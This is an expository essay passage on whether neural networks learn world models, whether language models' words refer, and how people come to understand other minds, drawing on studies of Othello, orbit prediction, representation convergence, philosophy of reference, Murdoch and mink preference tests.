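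A map like this captures where things are but not how they change. Finding it also does not show that the model uses it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers removed information from a network and showed that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can read.

### Directions through an impossible Manhattan

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and a probe could usually identify which intersection a route had reached, so by the usual tests the networks had learned the map.

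Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can legally continue in the same ways. But a network trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only about 10% of the time. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted its directions, the map included streets that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets. These errors mattered when the network had to deal with detours. When the researchers forced a detour on 1% of turns, the share of journeys with a valid route fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A network trained on random wandering handled detours much better, presumably because its training routes included bad turns and what came after them.

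### Same floor, same answer

The taxi network failed at a harder version of the task it had trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead studied how a network learns a new task. When a few examples leave the answer open, every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some patterns over others. A network with a model of the lift should favour patterns in which new facts depend on which floor the lift is on.

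Their test, the inductive bias probe, doesn't look inside the network. In the lift example, they would give each floor a random label, 0 or 1, train the network a little further on 100 labelled records, and ask it to label some others. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compute two scores:

same-state score = P(same answer | same state)

different-state score = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

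The records "up" and "up, up, down" both end on floor 2, so they should always get the same label. Records that end on different floors should often get different labels. Both scores are necessary because a network that labels every record 0 does perfectly on the first and fails the second.

One of the test problems, in which a marker moves along a line of five positions, is essentially the same as the lift. Another is Othello. The table gives results for a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The untrained network had never seen a game or a record before the labelling task.

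| | Same-state score | Different-state score |
|---|---|---|
| Five positions, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five positions, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained transformer's top predicted move was always legal on the line and legal at least about 90% of the time in Othello. But learning to predict Othello moves did not make it more likely to treat two move sequences that led to the same board alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Four other network types did better than the transformer on the line but also had trouble with Othello.

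Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained one network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board but with the right legal moves. Merging boards this way suits an agent with one narrow task. A transformer also loses little by it, because it can go back over the whole list of moves before each prediction, much as the courier could reread the label on her parcel.

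This result is compatible with the earlier Othello study, because a network can use the board to find legal moves without relying on it when it learns something else. The different-state score is also a harsh test in Othello, because it penalizes a learner for expecting similar boards to have similar labels, which is usually sensible. Still, networks with better scores were also better at learning new facts about the board, such as which player had more discs.

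### Five laws of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned the force that explains them.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of coordinates. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R²* above 0.9999. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends on a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers further trained the transformer on small sets of quantities calculated from this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

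They also trained it to report the force on each planet, first with 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and then with a larger set of 10,000 systems. The predictions were poor. To see what law they followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula that fits them, running it separately on five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. In the formulas, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them.

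| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

In three of the five formulas, the force does not depend on distance. The network probably does not compute any of these formulas, since a search program has to return a formula even when the numbers follow no simple law. But the program found Newton's law every time with a comparison model that received the true states, so the search was not at fault.

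### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the cause to how the network received its data. The original experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own arbitrary code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two, so the network had to learn which places were close together.

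It only partly succeeded. A probe used to read the coordinates from the learned codes had an *R²* of about 0.86, not far below the score of Gurnee and Tegmark's world map. But the coordinates covered 100 times the distance from the earth to the sun. If positions are spread evenly over that range, the typical error is about 11 times the earth's distance from the sun, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun. A map that coarse may show which continent a city is in, but it can't be used to calculate a force that depends on the square of a distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store positions in a form their probe could not read.

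They made three changes to the training:

1. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby places started out with similar inputs.
2. They added random noise to the past positions in the training data. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space.
3. They varied how many past positions the network could see.

With 100 past positions, the network predicted well but still did not represent the force accurately. It had learned Kepler's solution instead. It did represent the force when given only two past positions. The *R²* values for the best probes were as follows:

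| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough because of how Newton's law works. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

Without the last term, the planet would repeat its previous step and move in a straight line. The last term is the pull of the sun, so a network given only two positions has to compute that pull, while a network given 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

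Both networks are accurate, in different respects. An ellipse is the correct path for a single planet around a fixed sun, and the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because it used 100 positions, which reduced the effect of noise in any one of them. It is the better model for predicting where Mars will be next year. But if a passing star knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to the whole record would be wrong, while the other network's rule for calculating the next step would still hold once it included the star's pull. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with a model of the forces could handle situations very unlike its training data.

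The experiment was easier than the original because the sun's pull depended only on the planet's position, so the network never had to discover the role of mass. The researchers also chose two positions and looked for force because they already knew Newton's answer. As they acknowledge, this method could not yet reveal a law that nobody has thought of.

### Do all networks end up with the same picture?

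If networks trained in different ways developed the same representation, the choice of training data might matter less than the orbit experiments suggest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. As image networks and text networks grow larger, their representations become more alike in which things they place close together and which far apart. The paper suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

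Their main measure used 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, it finds the ten nearest images according to an image network and the ten nearest captions according to a text network, then counts how many pairs appear on both lists. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Back into Plato's Cave* and got a score of 0.135, or an average of between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

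When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. That is still well above chance, but pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two image networks, scored between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same enlargement. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so it is the match in both networks. In a large one, the nearest match can be a car in the same pose for the image network and a caption about the same make for the text network. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, and recent, stronger language models did not continue the upward trend when ranked by tests of reasoning.

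Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that evidence for overall convergence largely disappears after correcting for network size, while agreement about which items are near neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues think this remaining agreement reflects only the same broad categories.

Other results favour the hypothesis. For each word, there is a direction in which changing a network's activity most increases its tendency to produce that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly turned one network's directions into another's, even for words left out of the fitting. Researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal activity for one region of an image in a model that describes pictures.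 The model's description then named a different object in that region. So at least some of the shared structure affects what networks do.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two kinds of data must lead to the same solution, up to a rotation, if both depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Captions and photographs meet this condition only roughly, since many photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticizes Huh and colleagues for assuming a perfect one-to-one match between events and what each sensor records.

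Even complete convergence would not show that the models are accurate. Two atlases that copied the same wrong coastline would agree, and networks trained on the same internet may share its mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that convergence does not settle what a representation is about. Newman's objection applies here, since a shared pattern of distances is only structure. The paper suggests looking at the tasks a network uses the representation for.

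### Pendulums on video

Video-generating networks are the most literal candidates for world models, and several robotics groups now use them to predict what will happen. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these networks the first frame of an experiment and measured whether the rest of the video obeyed the laws of physics. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, and two pendulums of equal length should swing in time even if one is heavier. The tests use ratios like these because nobody knows how many metres a generated pixel represents.

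Across 40 tasks and 1,280 videos, the best model scored 57.76 out of 100. A video got no marks for physics if objects vanished or changed identity, while a steady, continuous video got some marks for that alone. The score is therefore not the percentage of the time the model got the physics right.

Other tests give far higher scores. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) tested several models on WorldModelBench, which looks for five kinds of physical violation, such as objects passing through each other. Google's Veo 3 scored 4.80 out of 5 and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 4.84. Gao and colleagues did not test either of these, so the gap may partly reflect different models. But a pendulum that swings slightly too slowly would fail a measurement even if a casual viewer noticed nothing wrong.

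Tests of language models show a similar gap between plausible and correct predictions. In *ScratchWorld* (2026), seven models received a complete description of a simple program's state and had to predict the result of one action. Most models chose the wrong items to change, and even the strongest often got the new values wrong. A high overall score would have meant little, because most items stay the same and copying the old state would have got 91.4% of them right.

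*CivWorldBench* (2026) tested whether models that forecast a simulated society well can also predict what an intervention would do to it. Skill at one did not reliably carry over to the other. Most models predicted better than chance whether an intervention would raise or lower a quantity, but nearly all misjudged the size of the effect so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

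### When a language model writes the model

A language model can also write out a world model as a list of states, actions and probabilities that an ordinary planning program can use. This written model may differ from whatever the language model represents internally, but people can inspect it line by line.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to generate world models for nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 ran without internal errors, but only 28 of those exactly matched a reference model that people had written.

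They also scored partial matches, combining the share of the reference that a result reproduced with the share of the result that the reference supported. The average score was 0.366 out of 1. Llama 3.3 70B matched the reference exactly in 9 of its 27 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 8 and Claude Opus 5 in 1. In the games, the models mostly added things that were not there. In open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce resources, most models left out things that should have been there.

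Some of the mismatches may be harmless. One person might describe a game with one state where another uses two, and the score penalizes the difference even if both descriptions are reasonable. The comparison also stopped after three moves, and the researchers switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do.

Other mismatches change the rules of the game. One game allowed only two levels of bid, and its instructions ruled out inventing others. Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four levels and 101 states that passed every check for internal errors. A planning program could search that version perfectly and still recommend a bid that the original rules forbid.

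## Do a language model's words refer to things in the world?

A language model that writes out the wrong rules for a game seems to have made a mistake about that game. A misprinted map of Leeds is wrong about Park Row only because a label on it refers to Park Row. Similarly, if the model's words refer to nothing, the rules it wrote aren't wrong about the game or anything else.

Some people doubt that a language model's words refer to things in the world because the model learns mostly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. It may process the word "coconut" millions of times without any contact with a coconut.

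### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) gives the best-known argument that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A as if it were B.

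The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't build one. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A sent similar messages, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A. She has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what she means.

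The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about the world.
2. A system that learns only to predict text receives only the expressions.
3. Expressions alone, however many there are, do not contain enough information to work out what they are related to.

If all three premises are true, the system cannot learn meaning. To support the last one, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on a large public website, without showing it what any program does, then asking it to run one. They concede that some of this code includes tests that list inputs with the correct outputs, and that a learner able to interpret those tests would have part of what it needs. They also accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with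 text.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test of conversation. When they asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, the bear question, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about both bears and catapults, partly because their training text covers these subjects, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could reply that developers no longer train chatbots on text prediction alone, or that good advice does not prove a grasp of meaning. But the second reply would also prevent them from using the octopus's bad advice as evidence for their view.

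### Ants and a logic student

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. All he has read about Peano is one short article that made the same false claim. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's only real belief about Peano is false, so what he knows cannot explain the difference. His word refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, as in Kripke's account of names.

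A language model trained on the same article gets the name from the same source. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's training data are words with histories, not just strings of characters, and that those histories can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them.

If they are right, the model's words could refer even if all three of Bender and Koller's premises are true. The octopus argument is about whether a system can learn what "coconut" refers to, but the word might refer to coconuts in the system's output even if the system never learns this. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech either, and his word "elm" still referred to elms.

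Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and sentences about Peano. Most people would presumably say that his "Peano" refers to Peano. This shows that someone can refer to things without having perceived them. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and readers may be relying on that when they decide his words refer.

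Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses those words, and they leave that question open. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a similar 2025 argument by Koch, who holds that models can inherit reference for proper names and some general terms.

### Which bat is stuck in the window?

Kripke required each speaker in a chain to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen think a speaker needs at most an implicit intention of this kind, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether a language model can have even an implicit intention.

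Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words cannot refer to things in the world. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is still false, because she meant the animal. Her intention settles what "bat" means, even though her listeners' interpretation would make the sentence true. They argue that a model has no such intention, so when it writes the same sentence, nothing settles which kind of bat the sentence is about.

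They extend this to words with only one meaning in a given language. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, so a speaker's intention also has to determine which variety of English she is using.

The example is a good objection to the view that a word's history is enough to settle what it refers to, because "bat" has two histories. But something inside a model may partly play the role of Sita's intention. A model represents each word as a *vector*, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" is different in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. If the model's state as it writes "bat" makes it likely to mention wings next and unlikely to mention willow, the state favours one meaning over the other. Researchers can look for such states, but finding one would not convince someone who thinks that intentions require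 consciousness or goals.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), Cappelen and Dever question whether conditions drawn from human speech should apply to machines. They accept Kripke's idea that what a name refers to depends on its history, not on how a system computes with it. But they think the standard accounts have "crippling anthropocentric biases" and want to loosen the conditions that merely reflect how humans do things. For example, one might drop the requirement of an intention and require only that whatever passes a word on preserves its reference. They also suggest that a string of words can have meaning because of how readers would understand it.

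The suggestion about readers may loosen the conditions too far. If the wind happened to blow sand into the shape of a sentence, people could read it as easily as a written one, but most would deny that it meant anything.

### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald raise that objection in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a language model is a cultural technology that passes on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original does, even if the original fell into a faulty copier by accident. They call this *derivative* reference.

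Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald consider a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names at random. From "Shakespeare was born in 1564" it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. The name comes from one human source and the rest of the sentence from another. A program that strings together random words might also produce a sensible sentence by chance, but they do not think that sentence would mean anything as a whole. Language models are more like the program that swaps names. Their sentences make sense because their training text does, and models trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

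The words in most of what models write could inherit their reference from human writing, as the words in a library's books do. Newly invented names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model could not have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which would not have existed until the model drew them.

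Perhaps a human's intention gives the new name its reference. The model's makers might have intended its words to refer, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. Or the user might have intended the new name to refer to whoever the clues describe. But Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random program had generated the same prompt by chance, with no user to intend anything.

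A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, which would make it more like a librarian. According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who finds this view somewhat plausible should take the new names as some evidence that models have intentions. They do not try to prove the view itself.

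GPT-4 may not have settled on Robespierre. One of its clues, a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate (the commoners), fits the Abbé Sieyès better, though Sieyès was not executed. The model might have written clues that suited several revolutionaries without selecting one. Researchers could test this as they tested the Othello network, by looking for internal activity that encodes Robespierre, changing it to encode Danton, and seeing whether the remaining clues then fit Danton.

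### Trained to be right

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words. In 1990 Stevan Harnad used this example to explain the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a computer's symbols could mean anything apart from what people read into them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for the vectors in a neural network. Connecting word vectors to picture vectors does not solve it, because something must still connect the picture vectors to the world.

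One proposed answer is a version of the theory that explains how a frog's brain signal can misrepresent a pellet. On this theory, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so, meaning that evolution or learning preserved the state because it carried that information. A language model's states can carry information about uranium because people who know about uranium wrote some of its training text. It is harder to explain how the states acquire the function of carrying that information, since training on text prediction rewards a model only for getting the next word right.

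However, developers usually train models further on human ratings. If raters prefer the more accurate of two answers, training strengthens the internal states that help the model answer accurately, and accuracy depends on the world as well as on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking facts, even if the model still makes mistakes. They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can have this effect in limited domains, such as Othello.

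In a 2024 paper, Grindrod objects that training on ratings is such a marginal adjustment that it could hardly determine whether a model's words mean anything, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is a separate question from whether its internal states are about the world. Many simple animals, for example, have internal states that are about their surroundings.

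A more serious difficulty is that raters can reward only what they believe is accurate. The owner of the diamond had the same problem, because she could end up training a reporter that tracked what people would believe instead of where the diamond was. Ratings might likewise favour states that track the raters' opinions. Those states would still be about something other than words, but not necessarily about uranium.

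### Cameras, arms and search engines

Many newer models process images as well as text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even these have only mediated access to the world. Mediated access alone cannot rule out reference, since people's eyes also mediate their access to the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer without a camera or a body, and that having them does not guarantee that it refers. They doubt that CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions, has states about the world, because its training rewarded only correct matches. This is debatable, since a caption usually matches a photograph because of what was in front of the camera. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. Its designers did not retrain the language model on the results, so the robot's body does not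 change what the model's words are about. RT-2's developers trained the network to control a robot, so its states may have acquired functions that concern the objects the robot handles.

The same reasoning applies to other tools. A search engine gives a model more text, and that text needs its own connection to the world. But if developers train a model on whether its programs give the right results, its success depends on more than text, and it gets the kind of evidence that Bender and Koller conceded could help a learner understand Java.

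### If people's words do not refer either

In *Words do not refer to reality*, Pietroski argues that even human words do not refer to things. He thinks meaning comes from the way people build complex concepts out of simpler ones. People can still think about things, just as a horse can when it sees an apple in your hand. A child can also connect a concept of apples with the word "apple".

If he is right, a model has no word reference to inherit, but Luke had none either. The remaining question is whether the model has concepts and whether any of them apply to apples. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account could still help answer that question, because the account is about internal states. The history of the word "apple" would matter only if it helped explain what those states are about.

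### Two identical models

Experiments can show how much a system can learn from text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, then tested whether the models could extend the pairing to other colours. Experiments could also show whether "Marion Starlight" stood for a definite person, and whether training on ratings produces states that track facts or raters' opinions.

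Other disagreements depend on what reference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match a fully trained model's exactly. On their account, only the trained model's states are about the world, because no learning process selected the untrained network's states. An interpretationist would have no reason to treat the two differently, since they behave the same way. No test of their answers or internal activity could settle the matter, because both would give the same results.

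The two networks' answers about whether a mushroom was poisonous would be equally reliable. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that neither network's answer would mean anything, but they allow that people can gain knowledge from such answers.

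## How can one treat well a mind one cannot fully know?

Someone who asks a neural network whether a mushroom is poisonous needs only a reliable answer, whatever goes on inside the network. But treating another person well depends on what that person feels and wants, and even after decades of marriage, nobody knows all of this about someone else.

### The mother-in-law looks again

In her essay "The Idea of Perfection", in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch describes a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, undignified and tiresomely childish, though she is always polite and never lets this show. Murdoch supposes that D has since emigrated or died, so M's behaviour towards her cannot change. M then reflects that she may be snobbish, old-fashioned and jealous, and decides to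 look again. She gradually comes to see D as simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish.

Murdoch thought M had done something good, although nobody watching her could have noticed any difference. Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* explains Murdoch's wider view that most of moral life lies in how people attend to one another from moment to moment. She took her idea of attention from Simone Weil, and Literariness' *Analysis of Iris Murdoch's Novels* (2019) quotes her description of it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She thought attending to someone was an endless task, because there is always more to D than M has noticed, and M's understanding of words like "simple" can keep deepening as she gets older.

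But M's new words for D are all kinder than the old ones, so perhaps she just wants to feel better about her son's marriage. Murdoch admits that some people would say M is deluding herself, but stipulates that love and justice move her in this case. According to *Iris Murdoch*, an introduction to her moral thought, Murdoch identified goodness with seeing people without distortion from one's own fears, expectations or wishes. By that standard flattery is a failure of attention, and looking again might equally have shown M that D was unkind. This tells M what to aim for, but not how to check whether she has succeeded, and with D gone she has no new evidence.

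### Loving someone for their qualities

In Murdoch's example, M replaces one list of D's qualities with a better one. J. David Velleman, who draws on Murdoch in "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999), argues that love is not a response to any such list. If a man loved his wife because she was funny and kind, he would have a reason to leave her for someone funnier and kinder. Velleman borrows Immanuel Kant's distinction between things with a price, which can be exchanged for an equivalent, and persons, whose dignity rules out such exchanges. On his view, love is an awareness of this value in a particular person, and it disarms the lover's emotional defences. The wife's jokes matter because her husband sees her through them. His love can therefore survive his mistakes about her, much as the name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel if he had not proved the theorem.

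Everyone has this dignity, so critics ask why the husband doesn't love everyone. Velleman answers that we can see it clearly in only a few people. A newborn is a harder case for him, because he thinks a person's value lies in the capacity to reason and care about things. A newborn has hardly begun to do either, but its parents love it anyway. Velleman seems right that love is for a particular individual, but his account of what love responds to in that individual seems less convincing.

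### The face and the stone

Descartes thought a finite mind could have an idea of something too great for it to comprehend, and Emmanuel Levinas applied this to other people. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he held that another person always exceeds anyone's idea of them, and he called the way they exceed it the "face". In the passage that the University of Texas at Austin's *Levinas Quotation* reproduces, he says the face continually destroys whatever image the viewer has formed, and denies that it is a "set of qualities forming an image". For Levinas, someone who meets another person is responsible for them before knowing what they are like.

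In his 1964 essay "Violence and Metaphysics", Jacques Derrida argued that to respect someone's point of view, you first have to represent them as having one, and your only model for this is your own. A stone has more detail than anyone can store, but nobody owes it respect for that. In a passage quoted in the Theopolis Institute's *Same and Other* (2006), Derrida argues that another person is other, "and not a stone", because that person can say "I" too. He did not regard this difficulty as a refutation of Levinas. Law (2022), in *Derrida, originary violence and metaphysics of presence*, quotes his later remark that faced with thinking like Levinas's, "I never have an objection".

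Derrida's point matters in practice because a host who wants to be generous to a guest with a nut allergy has to represent the allergy correctly, and respecting the guest's mystery is no substitute for that. Levinas can accept this because he describes the relation to another person as conversation, and in conversation the guest can tell the host about the allergy.

### Imagining and asking

Many people think they can understand others better by imagining themselves in the others' position. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested whether this works in 25 experiments. They first described some of the tests to 336 people, of whom 68% predicted that imagining the other person's position would make participants more accurate and 16% predicted it would make them less accurate.

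In the first 15 experiments, participants tried to identify strangers' emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, or to tell whether someone was lying or faking a smile. Some were told to imagine themselves in the other person's place, and a control group got no special instructions. The next nine experiments used richer material, such as couples predicting each other's favourite activities and strangers predicting which jokes someone would like. Across all 25 experiments, those told to imagine this were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect varied between experiments, so the safer conclusion is that imagining did not help.

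The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with each of 20 statements of opinion. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

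| What the predictor did | Predictions exactly right | Predictions they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Picking numbers at random would have got about 2.9 right. As expected, people did better after hearing the answers, though they still had to turn a spoken opinion into a number. Surprisingly, those who had asked about everything were hardly more confident than those who had guessed. Asking about half the statements helped only with that half, but the statements were chosen to be unrelated. In ordinary life, one answer often helps you predict another.

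Imagining made people rely less on their own opinions in some of the tests. But your own opinions can be a good guide to those of someone like you. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming they agreed about everything. Imagining adds no new information, so it helps only if it leads people to make better use of what they already know. The control groups were free to imagine too, so the experiments measure only the effect of telling people to imagine.

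Murdoch's M examines her own snobbery rather than imagining being D, and these experiments did not test that kind of self-examination. But they do suggest that feeling sure you have understood someone is poor evidence that you have. If D had moved abroad rather than died, M could have checked her new view of D by writing to her.

### The wedding list

People also disregard what others have already told them. Gino and Flynn (2011), in *Give them what they want*, report five studies of gifts. In one, married people thought about wedding gifts, either as givers or as recipients. Recipients appreciated requested gifts more than unrequested ones, but givers expected both to be equally welcome. Givers overestimated how thoughtful it would seem to choose something themselves. According to the abstract, as quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Are the best gifts surprises or things the recipient specifically asks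 for?*, givers were more willing to buy what the recipient wanted when the recipient asked for one particular thing instead of giving a list. Givers also thought money would be less welcome than a requested gift, while recipients preferred the money.

Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct, which she denies, in four other papers, so it helps that other researchers have found related gaps between what givers choose and what recipients want. Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2016) found that givers choose more specific gifts than recipients would like. Eyal and colleagues point out that researchers study gifts because givers and recipients are known to disagree about them. In such cases, imagining the other side can improve people's predictions just by making them rely less on their own view, even if they learn nothing about the particular person.

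Asking has limits too, because people sometimes lie or don't know what they want. The pointers problem also arises, since people want things as they picture them. A child who asks for a puppy may be picturing one that never chews shoes or needs a walk in the rain. Her parents need to know about puppies as well as what she said to work out whether she would be glad to have one.

### Sixteen mink and a swimming pool

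Because researchers cannot ask an animal what it wants, they use preference tests to find out what it will work for. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used one to settle a dispute about fur farms, which kept mink in wire cages about 90 centimetres long. Critics said the animals were frustrated because they could not roam, hunt or swim. Defenders replied that mink that were healthy and bred well must have adapted to captivity.

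The researchers gave 16 farm-raised mink a standard cage with doors to seven compartments. Six each held something different: a pool of water, a raised platform, a hay nest, a tunnel, toys, or unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone. Each week the researchers made the doors heavier, from no added weight up to 1.25 kilograms.

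The researchers could then measure value much as economists do. If a heavier door halves an animal's visits to the toys but reduces its visits to the pool by only a tenth, the pool matters more to it. They also recorded the heaviest door each mink would push and how much effort it spent in total. The pool came first on all their measures. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay nest, which came second.

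The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% when they had no food and by 34% when they had no pool, but did not rise when they lost the nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues concluded that even after more than seventy generations in captivity, mink on fur farms are probably frustrated, mainly because they cannot swim.

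This is good evidence that these mink wanted to swim, but weaker evidence about how they felt when they couldn't. Cortisol also helps the body supply energy, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also tended to have the largest rise in activity, so some of the cortisol increase may reflect searching rather than distress. These mink had also used the pool before they lost it, and a mink that has never seen a pool might not miss one.

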